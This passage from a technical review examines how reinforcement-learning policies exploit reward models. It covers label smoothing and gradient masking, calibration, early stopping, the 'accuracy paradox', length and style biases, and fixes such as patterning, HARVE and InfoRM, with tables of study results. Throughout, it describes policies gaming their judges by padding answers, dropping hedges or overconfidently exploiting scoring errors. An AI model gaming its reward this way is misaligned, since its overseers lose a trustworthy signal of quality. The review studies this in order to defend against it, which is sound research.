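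Part of their explanation was that smoothing reduces the gradients an attacker follows. But smaller gradients don't protect a classifier if the score gaps shrink equally. Let z_y be the score of the correct class and z_k that of a wrong one. If the scores change linearly, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε succeeds when

ε ≥ (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁,

where the gradients are with respect to the pixels and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. Dividing all the scores by T leaves this threshold unchanged. Goibert and Dohmatob's formula has a constant 1 in place of the score gap, so smaller gradients seem protective on their own.

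A year later, Fu, Chen and colleagues tested the defense with stronger attacks in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and smoothed the labels so heavily that the correct class had a target probability of only 0.19. The table compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on adversarial examples.

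| Attack | Smoothed labels | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| Standard gradient attack, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| Gradient attack with varied starting points | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| Images that fooled an ordinary classifier | 8.2% | 85.2% |

Fu, Chen and colleagues concluded that label smoothing gives neither real nor stable robustness. Almost every image had an altered version within the allowed distance that the smoothed classifier got wrong. Label smoothing appeared to be the better defense against the standard attack because that attack failed to find these versions.

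The attack failed because it follows the local slope. Smoothing can make the loss surface nearly flat around the training images, and the weak slope that remains may lead to a dead end even though a misclassified image lies close by in another direction. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. An attacker can get around it with larger steps, new starting points or gradients borrowed from another classifier. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, deliberately produced gradient masking with one training method, where increasing the label smoothing alone raised apparent robustness from zero to about 75%.

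Gradient masking doesn't stop a language model trained on sampled answers, because its training never uses the slope of the judge's score. The basic update follows

E[(r(y) − b)·∇log π(y)],

where b is a baseline, such as the average score, and the gradient is with respect to the policy's own weights. The judge contributes only the number r(y). If the policy happens to write an exploit that scores three points above the baseline, training makes that exploit more likely, however flat or misleading the judge's gradients are nearby. Sampling many different answers also does much the same job as an attacker's new starting points. Smoothing can protect the policy here only by lowering the exploit's score relative to other answers.

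Masking could still mislead a developer who tests a reward model with gradient-based attacks, since one trained on softened labels might pass the test and then fail in training. Image generators that receive gradients through the reward model are a partial exception, because masking might slow them in exploiting it, as it slows an attacker.

### Calibration and policy results measured together

A direct test would change a reward model's calibration without changing how it ranks responses, then measure exploitation at several levels of optimization pressure. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 even measure both calibration and policy results. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, leaves out policy training so that the effects of training don't obscure the quality of the estimates.

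An earlier paper, *InfAlign* (2024), reports that calibrated reward models are less prone to exploitation, but its test measured accuracy. The team added a fixed phrase, such as "Sure", to the preferred answers in the training data, then added it to the rejected answers in the test data. Calibrated reward models kept more of their accuracy. An order-preserving correction can't change accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores higher, so the procedure must have changed some rankings as well.

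Shum and colleagues found that two of their early judges gave almost the same improvement, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, when picking the best of several attempts to fix a bug. In reinforcement learning, training with the first judge improved steadily, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed. The first judge's calibration error was a third of the second's.

However, the second judge was also worse at telling successful attempts from failures. Its chance of scoring a random success above a random failure was 9.5 percentage points lower. Best-of-n depends mostly on the top of the ranking, but reinforcement learning also uses the scores of mediocre and bad attempts, so poor ranking could explain the collapse even if poor calibration had no effect. Poor ranking could also explain the gap between Shum and colleagues' final policies. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line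 tasks, a policy trained with a poorly calibrated judge scored 15.0%, compared with 31.3% for the policy trained with their best judge. They didn't include a recalibrated version of the poor judge in this comparison, which would have helped separate the two explanations if it had kept the same ranking.

Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge they recommend, came closer to a controlled comparison. They compared two judges that use the same 27-billion-parameter base model to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, one through a specially trained output layer and the other through the model's ordinary next-word probabilities. They calibrated both judges on 1,024 labeled answers from other models, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against each for 100 steps.

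| | Trained output layer | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error on the policy's answers | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Policy's accuracy on MATH500 | 76.8% | 75.5% |

Halving the calibration error came with a gain of 1.3 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The starting policy scored 72.2%, and a policy trained on the correct answers scored 76.9%, so there was little room for a better judge to improve the score. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so neither judge could provide much training signal.

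The comparison also provides little evidence about overconfidence, because both judges scored the policy's answers too low on average. The better-calibrated judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, and the other judge's stayed 9 to 13 points below. Subtracting the same amount from the reward of every answer in a group would not have affected training.

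When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that it usually failed, the better judge was overconfident. Its average predicted probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. Yet the share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout the 50 training steps, and the policy's MATH500 accuracy rose by 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 points for a policy trained with the answer key. The judge-based reward averaged 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, partly because it gave credit for correct steps, whereas the answer key gave 1 and 0. Despite the judge's overconfidence, the gap between its rewards for right and wrong answers was too small.

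## Is a more accurate judge easier to exploit?

Stopping a reward model's training early usually makes it less accurate. A developer might accept lower accuracy if stopping early also made the reward model harder to exploit. Some experiments suggest that policies learn more from a mediocre reward model than from an accurate one.

Such results could support three claims. The weakest is that accuracy is an incomplete measure of a judge, so training against equally accurate judges can produce very different policies. A stronger claim is that some ways of raising accuracy make a judge easier to exploit. The strongest is that lowering a judge's accuracy makes it more robust, and the case for deliberate underfitting depends on something close to this claim.

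### The Accuracy Paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of Google's T5 to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate judges, all based on Longformer, a model designed for long texts, scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The weaker judges were earlier training checkpoints of the stronger ones, so the comparison is close to a test of early stopping.

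| Criterion | Judge's training steps | Judge's held-out accuracy | Accuracy of the evaluating judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

Chen and colleagues trained the policies with PPO and scored them at regular intervals with a separate evaluating judge for each criterion. For every criterion and policy size, training with a moderately accurate judge produced the best policy. They conclude that very accurate judges lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones keep training balanced and stable.

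### Light pressure and lucky winners

The experiment never applied heavy optimization pressure. Training used a KL penalty and stopped if the policy's KL divergence exceeded 20, a limit that Chen and colleagues set to prevent exploitation. As a rough comparison, the gold score in the first round of the iterated RLHF experiment turned negative only after about 200 nats. The results therefore compare how useful the judges are for training under moderate pressure, and provide little evidence about which of them a policy could exploit.

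The evaluating judges were hardly more accurate than the best training judges, and they were wrong on 22% to 30% of test cases. A policy could score higher by writing better answers or by writing answers that the evaluators overrate. Any mistakes the evaluators shared with the most accurate training judges should have favored the policies trained with those judges, so shared mistakes don't explain the paradox. But they make small differences between policies hard to trust.

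Chance is a more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues used one random seed and picked the top-performing combinations of judge and training length. If there were ten judges and accuracy made no difference, the top-performing judge would be neither the most nor the least accurate 80% of the time, and this would happen for all three criteria 51% of the time. The three policy sizes appear to share the same judges and evaluators, so agreement between them adds less evidence than it seems to.

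Their measurements don't show a common mechanism either. Compared with the most accurate judge, the winning judge gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and less variable ones for factuality, and lower and more variable ones for completeness. Overfitting is also an odd explanation, because it usually lowers accuracy on held-out data, and the supposedly overfit judges had the highest held-out accuracy.

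The result isn't good evidence that softer scores reduce exploitability, either. The training settings list fixed rewards of +0.3 and −0.3 for relevance, and +0.5 and −0.5 for factuality. If the judges' verdicts were converted to these fixed amounts, an early checkpoint's lower confidence did not soften the rewards the policy received.

Later work on reasoning tasks found no advantage in using inaccurate rewards over correct ones. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared correct rewards with several noisy alternatives, and the correct ones gave the largest improvements for both model families in every task domain. Policies that were already strong at a task sometimes improved even with random rewards, but not by more than they did with correct ones.

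### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

There is a sounder reason why an accurate judge can produce a worse policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of policy training also depends on how far apart they are. They measure this separation by the reward variance,

Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])²],

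where both averages run over the answers y that the policy writes to prompt x. It equals half the average squared score gap between two answers drawn independently from the policy. An answer that the policy almost never writes therefore contributes almost nothing.

Suppose a policy writes three answers to a prompt, and two judges score them on the same scale from −1 to 1.

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Accurate judge | Inaccurate judge |
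|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.95% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mediocre | 49.95% | 0.98 | −1.00 |
| Terrible | 0.1% | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The accurate judge ranks all three correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.004, because it gives nearly equal scores to the two likely answers. The inaccurate judge ranks the terrible answer above the mediocre one, yet its variance is about 1. In basic policy-gradient training, the inaccurate judge's initial push toward the good answer and away from the mediocre one is 100 times as strong. (Standard GRPO would mostly erase this difference, because it rescales the scores within each group.)

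Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var(r)^(−1/3), where Var(r) is the variance of the judge's scores. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. Halving every score cuts the variance to a quarter and makes the minimum about 1.6 times as long. A smoothed judge can therefore also look more robust than it is because learning is slower.

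They tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of two kinds of comparisons, those between the policy's own answers and those between answers from an existing dataset. They built a sixth judge by shrinking the gold model's score gaps without changing its ranking. They then put all the scores on a common scale, and the table shows some of these judges.

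| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate judge with shrunken gaps raised the gold score more slowly than less accurate judges did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training directly on the gold score. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold score, and a combination of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations cover only a few judges, including one that the team built to be accurate but to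 raise the gold score slowly.

The advantage of the less accurate judges didn't last. With longer training, the gold score leveled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall as the policy exploited them. Policies trained with accurate judges also tended to reach a given gold score with less KL divergence. The theorem by Razin and colleagues is about how fast a policy learns in a limited number of steps. They describe more accurate reward models as usually less susceptible to exploitation, and they prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-n.

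In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate on RewardBench (65.4) had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not the largest rise in the gold score.

### Mistakes that help a policy learn

A judge's errors can also speed up learning by keeping the policy away from answers that are only decent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple policy in which every answer has its own adjustable weight. Training raises an answer's weight at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

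Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.80, so the mediocre answer's weight grows at 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16, while the best answer's grows at 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018. The policy can settle on the mediocre answer and take a very long time to leave it. A judge that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would lead the policy directly to the best one.

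Here an inaccurate judge does produce a better policy, but only some kinds of error have this effect. Underfitting tends to move scores toward the middle of the scale, including those of poor answers. Shang and colleagues show that a middling score for a common but poor answer can stall a policy near that answer, even when the score is too low to cause exploitation.

They also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect training. Many exploits are rare at first, so this guarantee could apply to them, but it weakens quickly as training continues. With feature vectors of length 1, increasing training time from one unit to two makes the largest probability the guarantee allows about 22,000 times smaller.

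Shang and colleagues ran a related experiment that scored responses with exact rules instead of a learned judge. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each sometimes taught the policy only the easier one, whereas a coarser reward, given only for meeting both, taught both. In other cases, half credit worked better.

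### How well accuracy predicts the result

If more accurate judges were generally easier to exploit, higher accuracy should go with lower final quality under strong optimization pressure. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* with ten reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They varied accuracy by flipping different shares of the training labels, and used each model in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They then divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing against each proxy by the gain from optimizing against the gold model itself.

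More accurate proxies produced better policies on average, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the link weak because proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Calibration error was a much weaker predictor than accuracy. In a version of the test with five answers per prompt, accuracy had a rank correlation with the policy result of 0.66 under best-of-n and 0.67 under PPO, compared with 0.17 and 0.06 for calibration error.

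They also work out what accuracy would imply if a judge's only fault were random noise. With normally distributed quality and independent normal noise, a judge with accuracy a turns this share of its score gain into true gain:

real share = sin²(π·(a − ½)).

The relationship has this simple form, although the paper solves it numerically. At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the gain is real. At 75% the share is 50%, and at 90% it is about 90%. Under pure noise, then, losing accuracy always makes a judge worse.

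Some results were outliers that noise can't explain. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as n increased. With another, trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, even at similar accuracy. So accuracy doesn't determine how much a policy will overoptimize.

Theory also links larger errors to more exploitation. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a result that, under best-of-n, the loss of true quality from exploitation can grow at least as fast as ε√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the typical size of the judge's errors. At that rate, halving ε allows four times as many draws for the same loss. But ε measures errors in the judge's scores, and these errors can shrink even if the judge ranks no more pairs correctly.

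The link between accuracy and results is strongest when optimization is mild. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 judges and their best-of-16 results. In PPO runs with 17 judges, the scores identified poor judges, but all judges scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they were well matched to the policy being trained. Results dropped significantly, even for top-scoring judges, when the judge came from a different base model than the policy or was trained on a different distribution of prompts.

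Shang and colleagues found an even weaker link with 13 reward models and four policies. They tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking if the worse answers score below the policy's average, because training seldom moves the policy toward those answers. This measure usually predicted the gold gain better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

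Results for large reward models are similar. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and reports that the largest produced the policy with the best score on the chat benchmark ArenaHard. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model wrote longer and longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. A higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better policy, and the reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more.

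Mild tests can miss this vulnerability. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three baseline reward models performed similarly under best-of-n, but two of them degraded quickly under PPO. Human evaluation has the same limitation when optimization pressure is light. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes an experiment that collected 12,190 human votes on policies trained with nine judges, but each judge only chose from a fixed pool of about 16 answers per prompt.

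### Accuracy on the wrong comparisons

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a judge's benchmark accuracy and the quality of its policy the "proxy gap". Much of this gap may come from the choice of test pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 ways of testing 14 public judges on mathematics problems, where correctness measures quality exactly.

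They used each judge to pick the best of up to 1,024 answers, then plotted the judge's score for its picks and the picks' true accuracy as two curves against √KL. Their measure of overoptimization, γ, is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true-accuracy curve. It is zero when the judge's score matches true accuracy exactly.

One test used RewardBench's mathematics pairs, in which a person wrote the correct solution and an early version of GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. A stricter test used three correct and three wrong solutions from various models and counted a success only if the judge scored every correct solution above every wrong one. The table shows six of the judges, with results for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

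| Judge | RewardBench pairs | Strict test | γ | Correct answers, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1 7B | 79.9% | 39.4% | 0.42 | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 66.4% | 34.1% | 0.46 | 52.8% |
| InternLM2 7B | 94.9% | 31.3% | 0.60 | 46.0% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.7% | 18.6% | 0.78 | 37.8% |
| Beaver 7B | 60.4% | 9.0% | 0.97 | 29.6% |
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 95.1% | 8.1% | 0.99 | 26.2% |

Accuracy on the RewardBench pairs explained only 3% of the variation in γ across the 14 judges, while accuracy on the strict test explained 94%. Judges that did better on the strict test overoptimized less. Someone who looked only at the RewardBench results could conclude that accuracy doesn't matter, or even hurts.

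For example, the OpenAssistant judge's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions in its own step-by-step style. The judge had apparently been choosing by length, since the human solutions were originally much shorter than the machine-written ones.

We can infer only a limited amount from this, partly because γ is high both for a judge that never improves the answers and for one that improves them and then makes them worse. The public judges also differ in size, training data and design, so the correlation doesn't show what would happen if a developer made one of them more accurate. The differences were much smaller under PPO with a KL penalty, where the policies' accuracy ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%. The test that best predicted γ wasn't the best predictor of PPO results, so Kim and colleagues advise against designing benchmarks to match γ as closely as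 possible.

The optimizer also affects which comparisons matter. Wen and colleagues found that best-of-n results were easiest to predict from pairs of middling and poor answers, while PPO results were easiest to predict from pairs of excellent and middling ones. They suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the judge's agreement with the gold model about the best answers matters more.

### When higher accuracy has a cost

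These results make it plausible that some gains in accuracy reduce robustness. Suppose a judge can't distinguish the better answer in 20% of test pairs, so it chooses at random and gets half of them right. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 60% of those pairs, a judge that learns to favor length in them gains two percentage points of overall accuracy. A policy can then exploit that preference by writing longer answers.

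Razin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the reward models they trained. Replacing all comparisons of the policy's own answers with comparisons from the dataset raised accuracy on the dataset by about 13 points but lowered it on the policy's answers by about 7. They report that policies trained with such reward models learn poorly and tend to exploit them. Raising accuracy on one set of answers can therefore reduce robustness, though here it also reduced accuracy on the policy's own answers.

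A less accurate judge can also lead to better results. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase training lowered accuracy on the original RewardBench chat and safety questions but led to better outputs, and one of the adversarially trained reward models produced a better policy despite a slightly higher held-out loss. In both cases, the developers trained the judge against a particular weakness, and the lost accuracy was at most a side effect. Losing the same amount of accuracy through underfitting doesn't give a judge the same protection.

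There is much less evidence that lower accuracy itself makes a judge harder to exploit. When Wen and colleagues lowered accuracy by flipping labels, policies generally got worse, including in PPO without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found more overoptimization with smaller reward models and with less data. The Accuracy Paradox is the main result in the other direction, but it didn't measure exploitation as optimization pressure increased.

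In the three-arm example, the strongest theoretical case for early stopping, stopping early helps by keeping the lucky arm from ranking above the best one. Even there, the benefit doesn't depend on making the judge less accurate about which arm is best.

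## Which errors can smoothing remove?

In the three-arm example, early stopping works because the judge's error comes from a single lucky comparison. A preference for long answers is harder to remove, because thousands of comparisons may support it. To separate these errors, we can write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + shared bias + run error.

The shared bias is the error that any judge trained on this kind of data would have. The run error is specific to one training run, with its particular random seed and sample of comparisons.

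### Averaging away one error but not the other

Suppose 25 judges trained on separate samples score three answers, and averaging cuts each run error to a fifth of its size.

| Answer | True quality | Shared bias | One judge's run error | One judge's score | Average of 25 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct but padded | 1.5 | +1.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
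| Wrong | 0 | 0 | +3.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The single judge ranks the wrong answer first, and averaging moves it to last place. But the padded answer still scores 0.6 points higher than the short one, and the gap would be 0.5 points even with infinitely many judges.

A penalty on large scores also shrinks an error learned from one comparison much more than an error supported by thousands. Suppose the longer answer won 60% of 50,000 comparisons, while only one comparison included an answer ending with a poem, and that answer won. Fitting each feature separately gives length a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and gives the poem an unlimited bonus. With a penalty of λ = 5 on the bonuses, the poem bonus falls to about 0.10 and the length bonus stays at 0.41. Smoothing the labels to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the length bonus to 0.32, but it also shrinks the bonuses for real quality.

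### What optimization does to a shared bias

A length bonus raises the reward on every prompt, whereas an error that affects one particular answer helps the policy only on that prompt. Training therefore constantly reinforces longer answers, and the policy can keep adding words. The bonus also raises the reward gradually across a wide range of answers rather than sharply at a few, so smoothing the reward leaves it in place too.

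Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) measured how much of a policy's increase in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the increase in reward remained. On a dialogue dataset, 27% remained, and on technical questions, 53%.

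Weakening the optimization pressure, by tripling the KL coefficient or dividing the scores by their running standard deviation, usually kept answers shorter than in the standard run. But in every run that raised the reward, the policy still ended up writing longer answers than it had at the start.

### What a judge learns first

Early stopping helps only against biases the judge learns late in training. As in the three-arm example, the first step of training follows net wins, which are 10,000 for length and 1 for the poem. Stopping early would therefore prevent the poem bonus but keep the length bonus.

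A feature's early effect on the score gap also grows with the square of how much the feature varies inside the network. Suppose correctness predicts 90% of the comparisons but varies only a tenth as much as length. After the first training step, length affects the score gap 25 times as much as correctness does, so a judge stopped there would be more biased toward length than a fully trained one. If the two features varied equally, correctness would have four times the effect of length. The order in which the judge learns features depends on which ones the pretrained network makes easy to use.

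Singhal and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in every training comparison over several epochs. Most gaps stayed near zero. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in comparisons the model confidently got right, and the shorter one in those it confidently got wrong. But they left out the first epoch and averaged over the rest, so this measures what the model learned strongly, not what it learned first. A direct test would compare the model's length bias with its accuracy on pairs of equal length at successive checkpoints.

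Their judges also exaggerated the tendency of longer answers to win. The longer answer won only 56% to 63% of the comparisons in the data, but the correlation between length and the judges' scores among answers to the same prompt was 0.55 to 0.72. Balancing the data, by removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, eliminated this correlation on two datasets but lowered accuracy by eight to nine points. On the dialogue data, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

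### The same bias in every run

More recent reward models allow a better test of whether this bias belongs to the shared term. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained reward models on the public Skywork comparisons, using five random seeds for each base model. They tested the models on RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The table shows average accuracy, grouped by which answer had the richer style.

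| Base model | Right answer richer | Equal style | Wrong answer richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8% | 67.2% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 71.5% | 46.6% |

When the wrong answer had the richer style, every group did worse than chance. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.7 points, compared with a gap of about 40 to 45 points between the first and last columns. Averaging over seeds, sizes or these two model families would therefore leave most of the bias. This fits the ensemble experiments, in which every member shared some of the same exploitable preferences.

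Wang and colleagues reduced the bias by reweighting the comparisons. Their method, patterning, estimates how giving a comparison more weight would change the judge's loss on each part of RM-Bench, then computes weights that should raise the loss where style helps and lower it where style misleads. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those comparisons the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

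The 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the misleading pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the pairs where style helps. Overall accuracy barely changed. The team used RM-Bench both to compute the weights and to measure the result, but accuracy on RewardBench 2, a partly independent check, fell by only 1.4 points.

The new weights also lowered accuracy by 44 points on safe requests where the right answer had the richer style. The judge should favor answering such requests, but the method had reduced the weight of comparisons in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. Restoring the weights of 2,112 such comparisons recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Long answers are sometimes preferred because they are better, so even a targeted correction can remove part of the true-quality term.

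### Flaws unrelated to length

Length bias is easy to measure, but shared errors can be much subtler. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one. In the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, a language model added a single flaw to an answer while keeping its length and structure, and law students checked the results. The other pairs come from an existing general benchmark. The table shows how often eight open reward models preferred the sound answer in the test set.

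| Reward model | Parameters | Preferred the sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 74.2% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 84.1% |
| FsfairX | 8B | 71.8% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% |

Larger models did better within the InternLM2 family, but size didn't reliably help overall. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter model did worse than a Skywork model with 3 billion parameters, and two models with 7 and 8 billion did worse than GRM with 3 billion.

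*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes GRM, a reward model designed to generalize better. GRM shares its hidden states, the network's internal features, with a second output that predicts text. The features must remain useful for language, which should limit how far training on comparisons can distort them.

GRM ranked fourth of the eight models. It was second best at rejecting answers to the wrong question, but when the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, it preferred the sound one only 21.4% of the time, the lowest result of any model on any kind of flaw. The Skywork model built on the same 3-billion-parameter base scored 8.7 points higher overall, but it was also trained on different data, so this comparison can't isolate the regularizer's effect. A judge could keep good general features and still learn from its data to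 reward unjustified certainty.

### Editing the last layer

HARVE, the method that gives the paper its name, removes specific preferences from a finished reward model without retraining it. It edits the last layer's weights, w, which multiply an answer's features to give its score. For each of the three or four kinds of flaw that a model handles worst, Liu and colleagues collect the training pairs on which it prefers the flawed answer. They average the differences in features, flawed minus sound, to get a direction. If P projects a vector onto the space spanned by these directions, the new weights are

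w_new = w − α·P·w,

where α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose the sound answer has features (1, 3), the flawed one has (3, 1), and the weights w are (2, 1). The sound answer scores 5 and the flawed one scores 7, so the judge ranks the flawed answer higher. The difference in features is (2, −2), and the part of w along that direction is (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting α times that part from w with α = 1 gives weights of (1.5, 1.5), and both answers score 6. With α = 1.25, the sound answer scores 6.25 and the flawed one scores 5.75.

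The chosen α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5 across the eight models. Because α was always above 1, the edit makes a judge penalize these directions rather than just ignore them.

The average rate of preferring the sound answer rose from 62.3% to 86.2% on the targeted flaws. Fine-tuning on the same 157 training pairs, mixed with five times as many general comparisons, reached only 69.6%. On the other flaws, five models improved and three lost 0.4 to 1.9 points. Average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose by about five points, partly because of one model's 21-point gain. Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench when choosing α, so it isn't a fully independent test.

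They also found that these errors weren't just a matter of style. Removing a general style direction alone lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points. Removing only what was left of each direction after taking out style raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7.

### Biases that move

HARVE's results come from fixed pairs of answers, and Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy against the edited models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers got shorter as intended, but the policy also became overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

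One possible reason is that a policy can shorten its answers by dropping hedges and qualifications. The penalty was also large, at 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, so it may have discouraged useful detail as well as padding.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish removing a bias from shifting optimization pressure to another bias, even if the evaluator knows every answer's true quality. To distinguish them, the evaluator must also examine answers from policies optimized against the corrected judge and track several biases at once. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to establish that a bias had been removed.

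Some biases are also hard to isolate. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them recent, and subtracted single directions from their features. This reduced biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, but it worked poorly for sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and for preferences among models' writing styles. Several newer models had the opposite length bias and penalized correct answers for being wordy, apparently because their developers had curated the data to prevent a preference for long answers.

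### Limiting what the judge can use

These corrections require someone to identify the bias first. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead limits how much information about an answer can reach the score. The aim is for training to discard irrelevant features without anyone having to identify them.

Their reward model first turns an answer into a short vector of random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution whose mean m and standard deviation s depend on the answer. A second network computes the score from this vector. Besides the usual Bradley-Terry loss, training penalizes the KL divergence of each number's distribution from a standard normal one:

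(m² + s² − 1 − log s²)/2.

If m = 0 and s = 1 for every answer, the penalty is zero and the number carries no information about the answer. Training keeps a feature only if it improves the predicted preferences by more than the penalty for encoding it. A feature unrelated to the labels doesn't improve the predictions, so training should remove it.

Smoothing can leave a preference for length in place, though, because length helps predict the labels. If the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons, knowing which is longer lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.673. A penalty strong enough to outweigh this 0.020 reduction would also remove genuine signs of quality that are equally predictive and incur the same penalty, because the method selects features by how well they predict preferences, not by whether they make answers better.

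Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score eventually fell, especially when 25% of the labels were wrong. With InfoRM, it kept rising, with or without wrong labels. But as in the ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues, the wrong labels were random and the experiment could not detect a bias in the gold model, so it mainly tests protection against random error.

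InfoRM was also tested by training policies on human comparisons of helpful answers, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Its policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 12.0%. It won 49.0% and lost 19.5% against a policy trained with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. These results suggest that the benefit extends beyond the simulation, although GPT-4 may share some of the biases in the human data.

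### Small average error, large loss

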